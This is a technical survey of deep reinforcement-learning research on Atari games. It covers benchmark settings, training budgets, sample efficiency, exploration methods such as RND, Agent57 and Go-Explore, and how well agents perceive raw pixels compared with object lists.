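The scores fell in every case, but some of the drops mean less than they seem to. In the third row, an agent that hit the ball as well as before would still lose about a quarter of its points, which would take STORM from 24.2 to about 18, close to the 16.4 it got. DreamerV3 lost far more than a quarter, though its score on the ordinary game varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 41.9) that the size of the loss is uncertain. The second row tests random action replacement rather than sticky actions. Random replacement is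 harsher because the substitute can be the opposite of the action the agent chose, while a sticky action repeats one it chose recently.

Barsainyan and colleagues also tested whether the agents' internal models had learned the randomness. In one version of Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a series of cities, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving the player to another city. The researchers repeated one action for 1,000 steps and compared the actual variance with the variance the models predicted. The actual variance was about 300 higher than in the ordinary game, while the predicted variance hardly changed. This suggests that the models had not learned the random moves, but the evidence is weak because a run of 1,000 steps contains only one such move on average.

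An agent can score highly under uncertainty without having learned to handle it. In another version of Bank Heist, where the city blocks were invisible in 75 per cent of frames, DreamerV3 averaged 850 points, compared with 562 in the ordinary game. It stayed near the city gates, robbed the banks close by and moved from city to city, so it seldom needed to see the blocks.

### What the standard settings change

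Researchers usually connect an agent to the emulator through a software library that processes the images, actions and rewards. Castro matches the library's settings to the parts of a Markov decision process, then trains DQN with different values, using five seeds for each, and shows that several settings have a large effect on performance. Castro reports the results as learning curves without summary numbers, so there is no simple measure of how large the effects are.

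**Frame skipping** repeats each action for several frames, usually four, so that the agent makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60. Bellemare and colleagues originally used five. With four, each transition covers four frames, and the agent can't react to anything in between. Skipping also reduces how much later rewards are discounted. With a discount rate of 0.99 per decision, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 22 per cent of its value after 150 decisions, but only 0.2 per cent after 600. The library usually merges the last two skipped frames by taking the brighter value of each pixel, because many Atari games draw some objects only in every other frame, a flicker that the glow of a 1970s television screen hid. Castro found that changing the number of skipped frames had a big effect on DQN.

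**Frame stacking** gives the agent its last few images at once, which in Breakout reveal the ball's direction. With four images and a frame skip of four, the oldest and newest are about a fifth of a second apart. Stacking changes only what the agent observes, not the game. It also had a big impact in Castro's tests. If a single image contained the whole state, adding older ones should make little difference, so Castro takes the result as further evidence that the games are partially observed.

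**Reward clipping** limits each reward to the range from −1 to 1. DeepMind introduced it for DQN because the points in some games are hundreds of times larger than in others, and clipping lets one learning rate work for all of them. However, the agent then learns to maximise something other than the unclipped score, which papers still report. In Breakout, every brick counts as 1 after clipping, so the agent has no reason to aim for the valuable ones. Castro makes this argument without an experiment. Bellemare and colleagues had used a gentler method in 2013, dividing all rewards by the size of the first one the agent received.

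**Reduced action sets**, the default in most libraries, leave out the joystick positions that do nothing new in a particular game. This makes learning easier because the agent wastes fewer moves, but it also gives the agent information about the game that it would otherwise have to discover. Castro found that this setting also had a large effect on DQN's scores. Machado and colleagues gave their agents all 18 actions in every game.

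**Ending the episode when a life is lost** changes the transition function. In Breakout, a player who misses the ball normally continues with the next life and loses only a little time. If the library reports the end of an episode instead, the agent learns that no reward can follow a miss, so missing becomes the worst thing it can do. DeepMind trained DQN this way but tested it on full games. Later work found that this setting can make agents worse. Machado and colleagues advise against it, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information. Castro again found a large effect.

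Popular libraries differ on this last setting. Castro writes that Gymnasium and Dopamine end an episode only when the game is over, while Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end it at each lost life. The latter two also press the fire button automatically in games that wait for it, so an agent playing Breakout doesn't have to learn to press it. If a researcher runs a new agent in CleanRL and compares it with DQN's scores from a Dopamine paper, the results come from two different tasks.

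Papers that follow a standard protocol can still differ in their settings. Most libraries shrink the screen to 84 by 84 pixels and convert it to greyscale, but *JEDI* (2026) uses colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, like earlier agents that learn a model of the game. Listing the settings in full, as Castro recommends, would take authors very little effort.

### How long the agent trains

In the original 2013 protocol, each agent trained for 5,000 episodes. This favoured agents that learned quickly, since in many games a better player survives longer and so gets more practice per episode. Researchers now count frames instead. The standard became the 200 million frames that DeepMind used for DQN. At 60 frames a second, this is about 926 hours, or 38 days, of continuous play. (Castro's paper prints "38 hours", which is a slip.)

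The second half of a 200-million-frame training run often adds little. When Machado and colleagues ran DQN on 60 games with sticky actions, it scored significantly better at 200 million frames than at 100 million in only 18 games. They ran each game five times, so they may have missed smaller improvements. They suggest reporting scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames so that others can compare their agents without training for the full 200 million.

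*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still uses the full budget of 200 million frames, with five runs on each of ten games, and uses 100 million for its secondary experiments. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) stops at 10 million frames, where DQN's mean human-normalised score is 0.25. DQN's mean in 2015, after 200 million frames on a somewhat different set of games, was 2.41. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its training budget. Castro cites work by Johan Obando-Ceron and colleagues showing that the ranking of agents can also change with the length of training.

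### Atari 100k and the tuning of SimPLe's rival

Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues set a much smaller training budget in the 26-game Atari 100k test, which allows 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames. This is 111 minutes of play, one five-hundredth of DQN's budget. The test measures sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. Sample efficiency matters for uses such as robotics, where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

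Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test along with SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains on the model's predictions. They reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow, which learns directly from play. In 2019, Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides showed that tuning Rainbow's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) made it significantly stronger than SimPLe. The tuned version became known as Data-Efficient Rainbow, or DER.

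One of these hyperparameters is the replay ratio, the number of learning updates per agent step. Rainbow learns from stored experience and normally makes one update for every four steps. That rate is reasonable over 50 million steps, but over 100,000 steps it gives only 25,000 updates. DER makes one update per step, four times as many. SimPLe's reported lead therefore came at least partly from running Rainbow with settings meant for a much longer test, and was not evidence that learning a model is more efficient.

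The best settings also vary from game to game. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, trained their agent on four games with replay ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Its scores on Bank Heist kept improving as the ratio rose. Scores on Alien and Amidar were better at 4 than at lower ratios, while those on Breakout were best at the low end of the range. A researcher who tunes a new agent but leaves the older one at its defaults can easily create a score gap between them without meaning to.

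### BBF and later results

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent called BBF. It reached an interquartile mean above 1.0 on Atari 100k, so by that measure it matched the human tester with about the same amount of practice. Another agent, EfficientZero, had done this in 2021 by learning a model of the game and searching through possible moves, but BBF does neither and needs much less computation.

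BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times as wide as in the standard version of that design. Enlarging the network alone had made its predecessor, SR-SPR, worse. With so little data, a large network tends to fit its early experience too closely and then has trouble learning anything new. To counter this, BBF resets part of the network at regular intervals, moving the image-processing layers halfway towards random values and restarting the final layers completely. It keeps its stored experience, so the network can relearn from it after each reset. BBF also uses a replay ratio of 8, a penalty on large weights, and an extra task of predicting its own future internal representations. After each reset, it gradually reduces the number of steps of reward used in each value update from 10, which speeds up learning, to 3, which makes the final estimates more accurate. It also gradually raises the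 discount rate from 0.97 to 0.997, so distant rewards count for more.

Atari 100k normally runs without sticky actions and covers fewer than half of the games, so Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether BBF had become too specialised. Adding sticky actions made no significant difference. The 29 games outside the test were harder for both BBF and DQN, and BBF's design choices helped even more there. After two hours of play, BBF roughly matched a DQN that had trained for hundreds of hours. They also let BBF and two older agents continue to a million steps. BBF kept improving, while SR-SPR gradually lost its lead over the still older SPR, so the two-hour ranking of those two would have been misleading.

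Progress on the test since 2023 has been modest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, which searches through possible moves at every step, as the best agent at that time. Chen and colleagues report slightly better results than BBF on most measures, but not on the mean:

| Atari 100k, 26 games | BBF | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
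| Interquartile mean | 1.045 | 1.070 |
| Median | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| Mean | 2.247 | 1.799 |
| Games above the human score | 12 | 14 |

The comparison does not give confidence intervals, and without them a difference of 0.025 in the interquartile mean is too small to count as an improvement. The comparison also leaves out both versions of EfficientZero.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combines five copies of BBF by averaging their value estimates. At a replay ratio of 2, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computing. A single network of similar total size scored only 0.72 and took 14 times as much computing as BBF, so the gain seems to come from averaging rather than size. But raising the replay ratio from 2 to 8 brings BBF alone above 1.0, an improvement at least as large as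 that from using five copies. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their agent to benefit from a higher ratio too, but did not have the computing power to test it.

Not every new agent is near this level. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 0.93 for its own agent and 1.25 for DreamerV3. Chen and colleagues list DreamerV3 at 1.12, which is another reason to be careful with small differences between papers. No single comparison covers all the recent agents under the same settings, so it is hard to say which is best in 2026. BBF's result from 2023 is still close to the top.

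### Two hours for an agent and for a person

Atari 100k gives agents roughly as much game experience as the human tester had. This removes the most obvious objection to the 2015 comparison, which is that DQN had far more experience than the tester, at 38 days. It also makes comparisons between agents fairer, as long as their settings match.

The two kinds of practice still differ in what the learner already knows, and in this respect the test is harder for the agent. A person knows from the start that balls bounce, that ladders are for climbing and that a shrinking bar is probably a bad sign. BBF's network starts with random weights, so it has to learn even that the paddle is an object.

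In other respects it is easier. The 111 minutes include only time in the game. BBF makes about 800,000 learning updates on that experience, which takes around ten hours on half a high-end graphics processor, so it can go back over the same few seconds of play many times. The 26 games also leave out much of what makes Atari hard. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, these games don't require advanced exploration or memory. Even among them, BBF beat the tester in fewer than half, although its interquartile mean was above 1.

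The budget also excludes the play used to design the agent. Researchers have spent years testing network sizes, reset schedules and discount rates on these 26 games, and no agent's total includes the hours of play those trials took. BBF's results on the other 29 games show that its settings are useful beyond the games in the test, but finding those settings took far more than two hours of play.

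## Exploration when rewards are sparse

Atari 100k leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, Skiing and Pitfall, which are notoriously hard for learning agents. An agent can play any of them for weeks of game time without learning what earns points. Much of the difficulty lies in exploration, which means trying actions to find out where they lead instead of repeating whatever has worked best so far. The usual method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This is enough in Breakout, because a paddle moving at random soon hits the ball.

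### Rare, delayed and misleading rewards

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground temple. The first room gives 100 points for picking up a key and 300 for opening a door with it. The player earns nothing for getting past the ladders, rope and rolling skull on the way to the key, and loses a life after a bad fall or a touch of the skull. Rewards like these are called sparse because they arrive only after a long correct sequence of actions. According to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), rewards in this game are hundreds of precise actions apart. An agent that never reaches the key gets no reward to learn from, which is why DQN scored 0.

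Skiing has a delayed reward. The player steers downhill through a series of gates, and the score is the time taken, counted as a negative. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but only at the end of the run. The gates are easy to find, but the penalty is hard to connect with a turn made half a minute earlier. If the penalty comes 600 agent steps (40 seconds) after the mistake, a discount rate of 0.99 leaves 0.2 per cent of its value, while a rate of 0.9999 leaves 94 per cent. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reprints a well-known list of Atari games by exploration difficulty, which puts Skiing among the easy ones. Yet in the paper's tests, Rainbow still averaged about −21,900 after 50 million frames, far below the human average of about −4,300.

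In Pitfall, the reward is misleading as well as sparse. The jungle has 255 rooms but only 32 treasures, and the player loses a few points for mishaps such as running into a rolling log. At first, an agent experiences almost nothing but small losses, so it learns to stand still or pace near the start, which earns 0 points out of a possible 112,000. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to a rescue robot told to find survivors and to avoid damage to itself. Early on, exploring damages the robot far more often than it leads to a survivor, so the robot learns to stay where it is.

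### The odds of reaching a first reward by chance

Suppose only one sequence of n actions leads to the first reward, and the agent picks at random from all 18 joystick actions. Its chance of success is (1/18)ⁿ, which is about 1 in 1.9 million for five actions and about 1 in 3.6 trillion for ten.

Real games are more forgiving, because many slightly different sequences reach the key. A kinder model treats the route as n choices, such as jumping at roughly the right moment, and gives random play an even chance of getting each one right. The probability of reaching the reward is then (1/2)ⁿ. DQN's full training run of 50 million agent steps would allow 500,000 attempts of 100 steps each:

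| Correct choices needed | Chance per attempt | Expected successes in 500,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 488 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 0.48 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.0005 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.0000005 |

Ten extra choices make the reward about a thousand times harder to find, so longer training hardly helps. Planning every move in advance doesn't help much either. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking one second ahead, with 18 actions at each of 60 frames, would take about 10⁷⁵ simulated steps.

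If the agent can save its place after each correct choice, it needs two attempts per choice on average. A route of 20 choices then takes about 40 short attempts instead of a million full ones. In practice the agent doesn't know which choices were correct, so it has to save many places and try continuing from each.

### Bonuses for novelty

Another approach is to give the agent a reward of its own making for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent then trains on the sum

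r = r_game + β · r_bonus

where β sets how much novelty counts. In a game with a small number of distinct states, the bonus could depend on how often the agent has visited each one. Atari has far too many screens for that, and most of them never recur exactly.

Marc Bellemare, Sriram Srinivasan and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts in 2016 to get round this. They use a density model, which estimates how probable a screen is, given all the screens seen so far. For each new screen:

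1. The model gives the screen a probability ρ.
2. The model trains on that screen once and gives it a new, slightly higher probability ρ′.
3. If the model were simply counting, with N earlier visits among n screens, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count, N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).
4. The bonus is 1/√N.

For example, if ρ is 0.01 and ρ′ is 0.010989, the pseudo-count is 10 and the bonus is about 0.32. After 1,000 visits, the bonus would be about 0.03. A new screen that resembles familiar ones gets a fairly high pseudo-count, so the agent doesn't receive a large bonus for every small change. With 100 million frames of training, the method reached 6,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

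Random network distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, needs no density model. One neural network, with fixed random weights, turns each screen into a list of essentially arbitrary numbers. A second network trains to predict those numbers, and its squared error is the bonus. The error is small on screens like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues trained their agent for 1.97 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists the resulting average scores as 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge and −3 on Pitfall.

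Both methods can go wrong when the environment contains noise. If a television in a maze shows random static, every picture is new, so the bonus never runs out, and an agent trained on novelty may stop exploring the maze and watch the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. The agent should seek out what it hasn't learned yet but could, and prediction error alone doesn't distinguish that from randomness.

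How badly this affects a method depends on what the method predicts. A method that predicts the next screen fails even if the television switches at random between five fixed pictures, because it can't learn which one comes next. RND handles this case because it only has to learn the right numbers for each picture. It still fails on static that never repeats. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge this weakness in their own method, which uses RND.

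One remedy is to reward the agent for how much its predictions have improved (its learning progress) instead of how wrong they are. Predictions of static don't improve, so the bonus fades. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent of this kind began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps, but that comparison is much less informative because 50 million steps is a tiny part of the method's normal training and the researchers had to rebuild it themselves.

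### Did the bonuses help in other games?

By 2019 exploration researchers usually tuned their methods on Montezuma's Revenge, and papers differed in the learning algorithm, the length of training and the use of sticky actions. Ali Taïga and colleagues removed these differences by adding each exploration bonus to the same Rainbow agent and training it with sticky actions for 200 million frames. They ran each combination of bonus and game five times.

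On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly worked. RND and two versions of pseudo-counts all averaged close to 5,000 points, well above ε-greedy, although the newer RND was no better than the older method. The other six games on the list of hard, sparse-reward games gave a different picture. These are some of the scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
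| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 1,921 | 2,347 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 320 |
| Freeway | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Pitfall | −4 | −14 | −4 |

None of these three agents had really learned Private Eye, the apparent exception, since a human averages about 69,600 points there. Across 60 games, the bonuses lowered scores about as much as they raised them, and the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on other games. Neither tuning on five easier games instead nor training for a billion frames changed the conclusion, although RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge with the longer training.

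Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. It replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a further incentive to return to it. The list of hard games was also out of date. Games were put on it because DQN with ε-greedy exploration played them badly, but a stronger agent now plays Freeway almost perfectly without any bonus.

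Researchers had more or less tuned and tested their exploration methods on one game, Montezuma's Revenge, and the study shows that a high score on it was weak evidence of better exploration in general. It also shows that some of the published progress probably came from better learning algorithms and longer training. The study doesn't show that the original RND agent was poor, because it tested each bonus on its own, without the other changes its inventors had made to their agents.

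### Agent57

Another weakness of novelty bonuses is that they give the agent no incentive to return to a familiar place, even if unexplored rooms lie beyond it. Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind described and addressed this problem in *Never Give Up*, then built Agent57 on that method in 2020.

Agent57 combines two measures of novelty. The first compares the current screen with those seen earlier in the same episode, and it resets every episode. A familiar corridor therefore earns a bonus again in the next episode, so the agent keeps passing through it to reach what lies beyond. The second, RND, measures novelty across all of training and raises the bonus for places the agent has not seen before.

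The agent learns 32 policies, ranging from one that maximises only the game score, with a discount factor very close to 1, to one that gives novelty a large weight and discounts future rewards more heavily. Separate networks estimate the future score and the future novelty bonus, because a single network was unstable when the two differed greatly in size. Before each episode, a simple learning rule chooses a policy, favouring those with high recent scores but occasionally trying the others. In an easy game, the rule can soon settle on policies that ignore novelty, which addresses the complaint that bonuses do harm where they aren't needed.

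Agent57 averaged about 9,350 points on Montezuma's Revenge, 18,750 on Pitfall and −4,200 on Skiing. The very high discount rate matters most in Skiing, where the penalty comes so late. Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games, so it passes the suite-wide test that the simpler bonuses failed. But it trained on 78 billion frames, about 41 years of continuous play. It also wasn't tested with sticky actions, as Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *First return, then explore*. MEME, its more efficient successor, averaged 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge and 7,821 on Pitfall with sticky actions.

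### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber, blamed the failures of novelty bonuses on two problems, which they called detachment and derailment. Detachment happens when an agent explores part of one area, moves to another, and has no bonus left to lead it back to the first. Derailment happens when the agent tries to return to a promising place but its own random exploratory actions prevent it from getting there. If 1 per cent of its actions are random, an agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a 500-step route without taking a random action. Many random actions are harmless, but a single one can be fatal on a narrow ledge.

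Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. In the version without game knowledge, it shrinks each screen to a tiny greyscale image and treats all screens that look the same at that size as one "cell". It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has seldom visited. A cell with 99 visits is a tenth as likely to come up as one with none.
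2. It returns to that cell by loading a saved copy of the emulator's state, without any exploring on the way.
3. From there it takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that it moves in a consistent direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route.

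The first phase uses no neural network and produces a recorded sequence of actions that would fail as soon as the timing changed. A second phase turns such recordings into a policy. The agent starts near the end of a recording and practises, now with sticky actions, until it scores as well as the recording did. Its starting point then moves back a little, and this repeats until it reaches the beginning of the game, so the agent always has a reward within reach.

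In the 2020 version, the first phase took 2 billion frames and the second usually took 10 billion. The finished policies averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, 6,954 on Pitfall and −3,660 on Skiing, all above the human average. When the researchers defined cells by the player's room and position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by level and the keys held, the averages rose to 102,571 on Pitfall and 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, the latter above the human world record.

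Critics objected to the saved states and the game knowledge because RND and similar agents had neither. On Pitfall, the early version averaged 59,494 points with game knowledge but found no reward without it.

Ecoffet and colleagues defended the use of saved states in 2019 by distinguishing two kinds of problem. In some, an agent has to learn in a world it can't rewind, while in others only the finished policy has to cope with chance, and the agent may train in any way that works. Robots often fall into the second group, because engineers usually train them in a simulator first. Ecoffet's team suggested a separate benchmark for each kind. They also admitted that searching in a simulator without randomness risks finding a route that no amount of later practice will make safe. At a busy road, for example, the search will find the exact moment to run through the traffic, when a longer route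 over a bridge would have been better to learn from.

A later version never loads a saved state. It trains a neural network to return to a chosen cell by passing through the cells on the recorded route in order, and the same network then helps with exploring. It averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. This answers the first objection well, because the agent has to make the journey itself under sticky actions. But this version used cells based on game knowledge, and the version without game knowledge still loaded saved states, so neither result meets both objections.

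Agents that explore well also find bugs in the game. In the 2019 experiments, 57 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and in 51 of them the highest-scoring route used a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems forever. The researchers filtered out those routes because the score would otherwise have measured how long the agent could exploit one bug.

### Tree search without an archive

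Mhammedi and Cohan, at Google Research, have since improved on these scores with a method that also loads saved states but doesn't need cells. Its Atari version runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for a short stretch. Copies that lose a life then restart from the position of the surviving copy with the highest score or, if there is a tie, the one whose screen is most novel by RND's measure. Every so often, the whole group restarts from that position. If every copy in a group loses a life, they all go back to earlier positions.

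On Montezuma's Revenge, this search found routes worth an average of 98,249 points in 400 million frames, compared with 24,758 points in 2 billion frames for Go-Explore without game knowledge. Without the novelty measure, it didn't complete the first level. Turning the routes into a policy took another 15 to 20 billion frames, so the search now accounts for only a small share of the total.

| Agent | Loads saved states in training | Uses game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
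|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | No | 8,152 | −3 |
| Agent57 (without sticky actions) | No | No | 9,350 | 18,750 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, learned return | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore, saved states and game knowledge | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | Yes | A little | 196,312 | 101,972 |
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |

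Mhammedi and Cohan describe their method as free of domain-specific knowledge, which is nearly right. During the search, they switched off Pitfall's 20-minute timer and treated any loss of points in that game as a death, which removes much of what makes its rewards misleading. They also wrote a detector for a newly discovered bug in Montezuma's Revenge that would have trapped the search in an endless loop of rewards. These aids are small compared with a map of the rooms, but they still depend on someone having seen the games.

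Standard algorithms still lag behind specialised methods. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a large set of Atari games to run on graphics processors, and still identifies Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing as bottlenecks for standard algorithms. The high scores in the table come from specialised methods, most of which need a simulator that can rewind.

### Language models as guides

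A person who sees a key and a locked door can guess that the key opens the door without needing 500,000 attempts. Language models have learned much of this kind of knowledge from text, and several recent projects use them to suggest where an agent should explore.

There is little evidence from Atari so far. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on hard-exploration games they were not trained to play. It describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model may identify the right next step but fail to carry it out, partly because it controls the character poorly. Models have improved quickly since then, so it is unclear how large the gap is today. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs a language model with a learning agent in Montezuma's Revenge, but only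 in the first room, where the maximum score is 400 points. The researchers also defined the important places in the room, three ladders and the right-hand door, by hand.

The results are clearer in text adventures, which don't require precisely timed actions. In *PriorZero* (2026), a language model proposes promising actions to an agent that plans with a learned model of the game. In two games with sparse rewards, the combined agent reached high scores much earlier than a similar agent without the language model, and it finished ahead in the long game *Zork I*. In a fourth game, *Detective*, the agent without the language model learned faster at first, but the combined agent later overtook it. The main comparisons used three seeds.

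The argument over game knowledge also arises again with language models. Montezuma's Revenge and *Zork I* are famous, and walkthroughs of both are very likely in a model's training data. A model's success at these games could come from general knowledge of how keys and doors work or from memory of the solution, and only a test on an unfamiliar game would show which.

### Exploration in the other two suites

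Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms every time, so an agent only has to find the key once and remember how. Many DeepMind Lab levels change their layout between episodes. In some of the DMLab-30 exploration levels, the software generates a new maze for each episode and hides a goal in it. A route stored from the last maze is useless in the next, so the agent has to learn how to search. In another level, the agent must collect coloured keys and open matching doors to reach a goal, and doing this in the wrong order can make the goal permanently unreachable. Such a level has sparse rewards, like Montezuma's Revenge, but no fixed layout. An archive like Go-Explore's could still help during training, but a high score would require a general way of searching.

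Meta-World removes most of the exploration problem by design, since its dense rewards guide the arm at nearly every step. Success on its tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent could have discovered how to do them by itself.

Other robot simulations suggest how much this helps. In their 2020 study, Ecoffet and colleagues had a simulated arm put an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only when it got there. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames, and adding a count-based novelty bonus didn't help, even with 2 billion frames. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames by loading saved states and grouping states into cells according to the gripper's position and its contact with the object. Of the training runs that followed, 99 per cent produced a reliable policy.

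Mhammedi and Cohan did something similar with a simulated human-like hand that had to open a door, hammer in a nail or move a ball. Their final policies worked from camera images and succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of trials. However, the search received an extra reward when the hand first touched the right object, and it abandoned any attempt in which the hand lost contact. A single extra reward gives far less guidance than Meta-World provides, but it means the search doesn't have to discover that the task requires the hammer.

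## Perception from raw pixels

A person watching Breakout sees a ball, a paddle and a wall of bricks, but an agent that learns from pixels receives only a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Nothing marks which pixels make up the ball, so the agent has to discover from the rewards which patterns in the grid matter. Researchers can instead give the agent a list of the objects and their positions, so that it only has to learn how to play.

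*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduced software that lists the objects in an Atari game and their positions. It can read the positions from the console's memory, so they are exact. Researchers can estimate how much an agent's score depends on vision by training the same learning method once on raw pixels and once on these lists.

### From the screen to an action

Most Atari agents have processed the screen in much the same way since DQN. In the version that Delfosse and colleagues used for their JAXtari experiments, the image goes through these steps:

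1. The software converts the colours to shades of grey. A full screen of 210 × 160 dots, with three colour values each, contains 100,800 numbers, and this step leaves a third of them.
2. It shrinks the image to 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers.
3. It stacks the last four images and scales all 28,224 numbers to lie between 0 and 1.
4. A convolutional layer scans the stack with 32 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, and produces a 20 × 20 map for each filter.
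5. Two more convolutional layers, with 64 smaller filters each, reduce these to 64 maps of 7 × 7.
6. A layer of 512 units combines the 3,136 numbers in those maps, and a final layer turns the result into a choice of action.

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. The total is high when the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation, so the same filter can find a ball anywhere on the screen. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. The final layer outputs value estimates in DQN and a probability for each action in PPO.

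About 95 per cent of the network's 1.7 million weights are in step 6, where every position on the maps has its own weights. So although the network can detect a ball the same way everywhere, it has to learn separately what to do about a ball in each part of the screen.

The first two steps also throw information away. Two colours of equal brightness become the same grey, and an object four dots wide shrinks to about two pixels.

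### Why Atari images are easy to read

Atari games draw their objects as sprites, small flat pictures placed on the screen. A given alien looks the same each time it appears, with no shadows or changes in lighting. The viewpoint is usually fixed, although the scenery scrolls in River Raid, and a few games, such as Robotank, use a first-person view. There are also few objects. Baghel and Chopra (*See, Symbolize, Act*, 2026) count 2 to 4 in Pong, 5 to 15 in Breakout and 20 to 50 in Space Invaders.

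Very little of the Atari picture is essential to the game. JAXtari can replace all the sprites in its games with plain single-colour rectangles without changing the rules. In DeepMind Lab's first-person images, by contrast, an apple looks larger as the agent approaches and disappears when a wall blocks the view.

Atari tests whether an agent can find small, unchanging shapes and follow their movement. A high score is weak evidence that the same network could recognise a cup from several angles or in poor light.

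### Pixels against object lists

If seeing were the main difficulty, an agent with an exact object list should do much better than one with only the screen. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO on 12 games with several kinds of input, for 40 million frames and with three seeds each. One input was the usual screen image and another was an object list. A third, which they call planes, was a set of black-and-white maps, one for each type of object, with a filled rectangle wherever an object of that type stood. These are some of the scores:

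| Game | Screen image | Object list | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 290 | 49 | 380 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 1,697 | 7,188 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 3,934 | 7,954 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 378 | 988 |
| Amidar | 565 | 199 | 526 |
| Boxing | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Agents did worse with the object list than with the screen in seven of the ten games with results for both. In Pong, they got a perfect score with every input, so that game can't be used to compare the inputs.

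The planes remove the background and spare the agent from having to recognise objects, but they keep the layout of the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man they more than doubled the score, which suggests that the ordinary agent was limited by its perception. In River Raid and Amidar they made little difference, so how much vision limits the score depends on the game.

Blüml and colleagues attribute the object list's poor results to the loss of spatial relationships. The planes also leave out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man and the river in River Raid, so missing scenery can't be the whole explanation. But the list covered only the last two frames instead of four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a list.

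Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific cause. In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal lanes to collect objects such as cauldrons. Suppose the player is at (1, 0), written as row and column, and a cauldron is at (1, 5). Later the player is at (3, 4) and a cauldron is at (3, 9). The right move is the same both times, but every coordinate has changed, so the agent has to learn the response twice. If the list gives positions relative to the player, the cauldron is at (0, 5) in both cases.

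They tested this on 13 games with PPO, using 40 million frames and five seeds. One list agent used a simple network, and the other used a transformer, which relates each object to all the others. The table gives interquartile means of the human-normalised scores.

| Input | Simple network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Object list, screen coordinates | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Object list, relative to the player | 0.77 | 1.10 |

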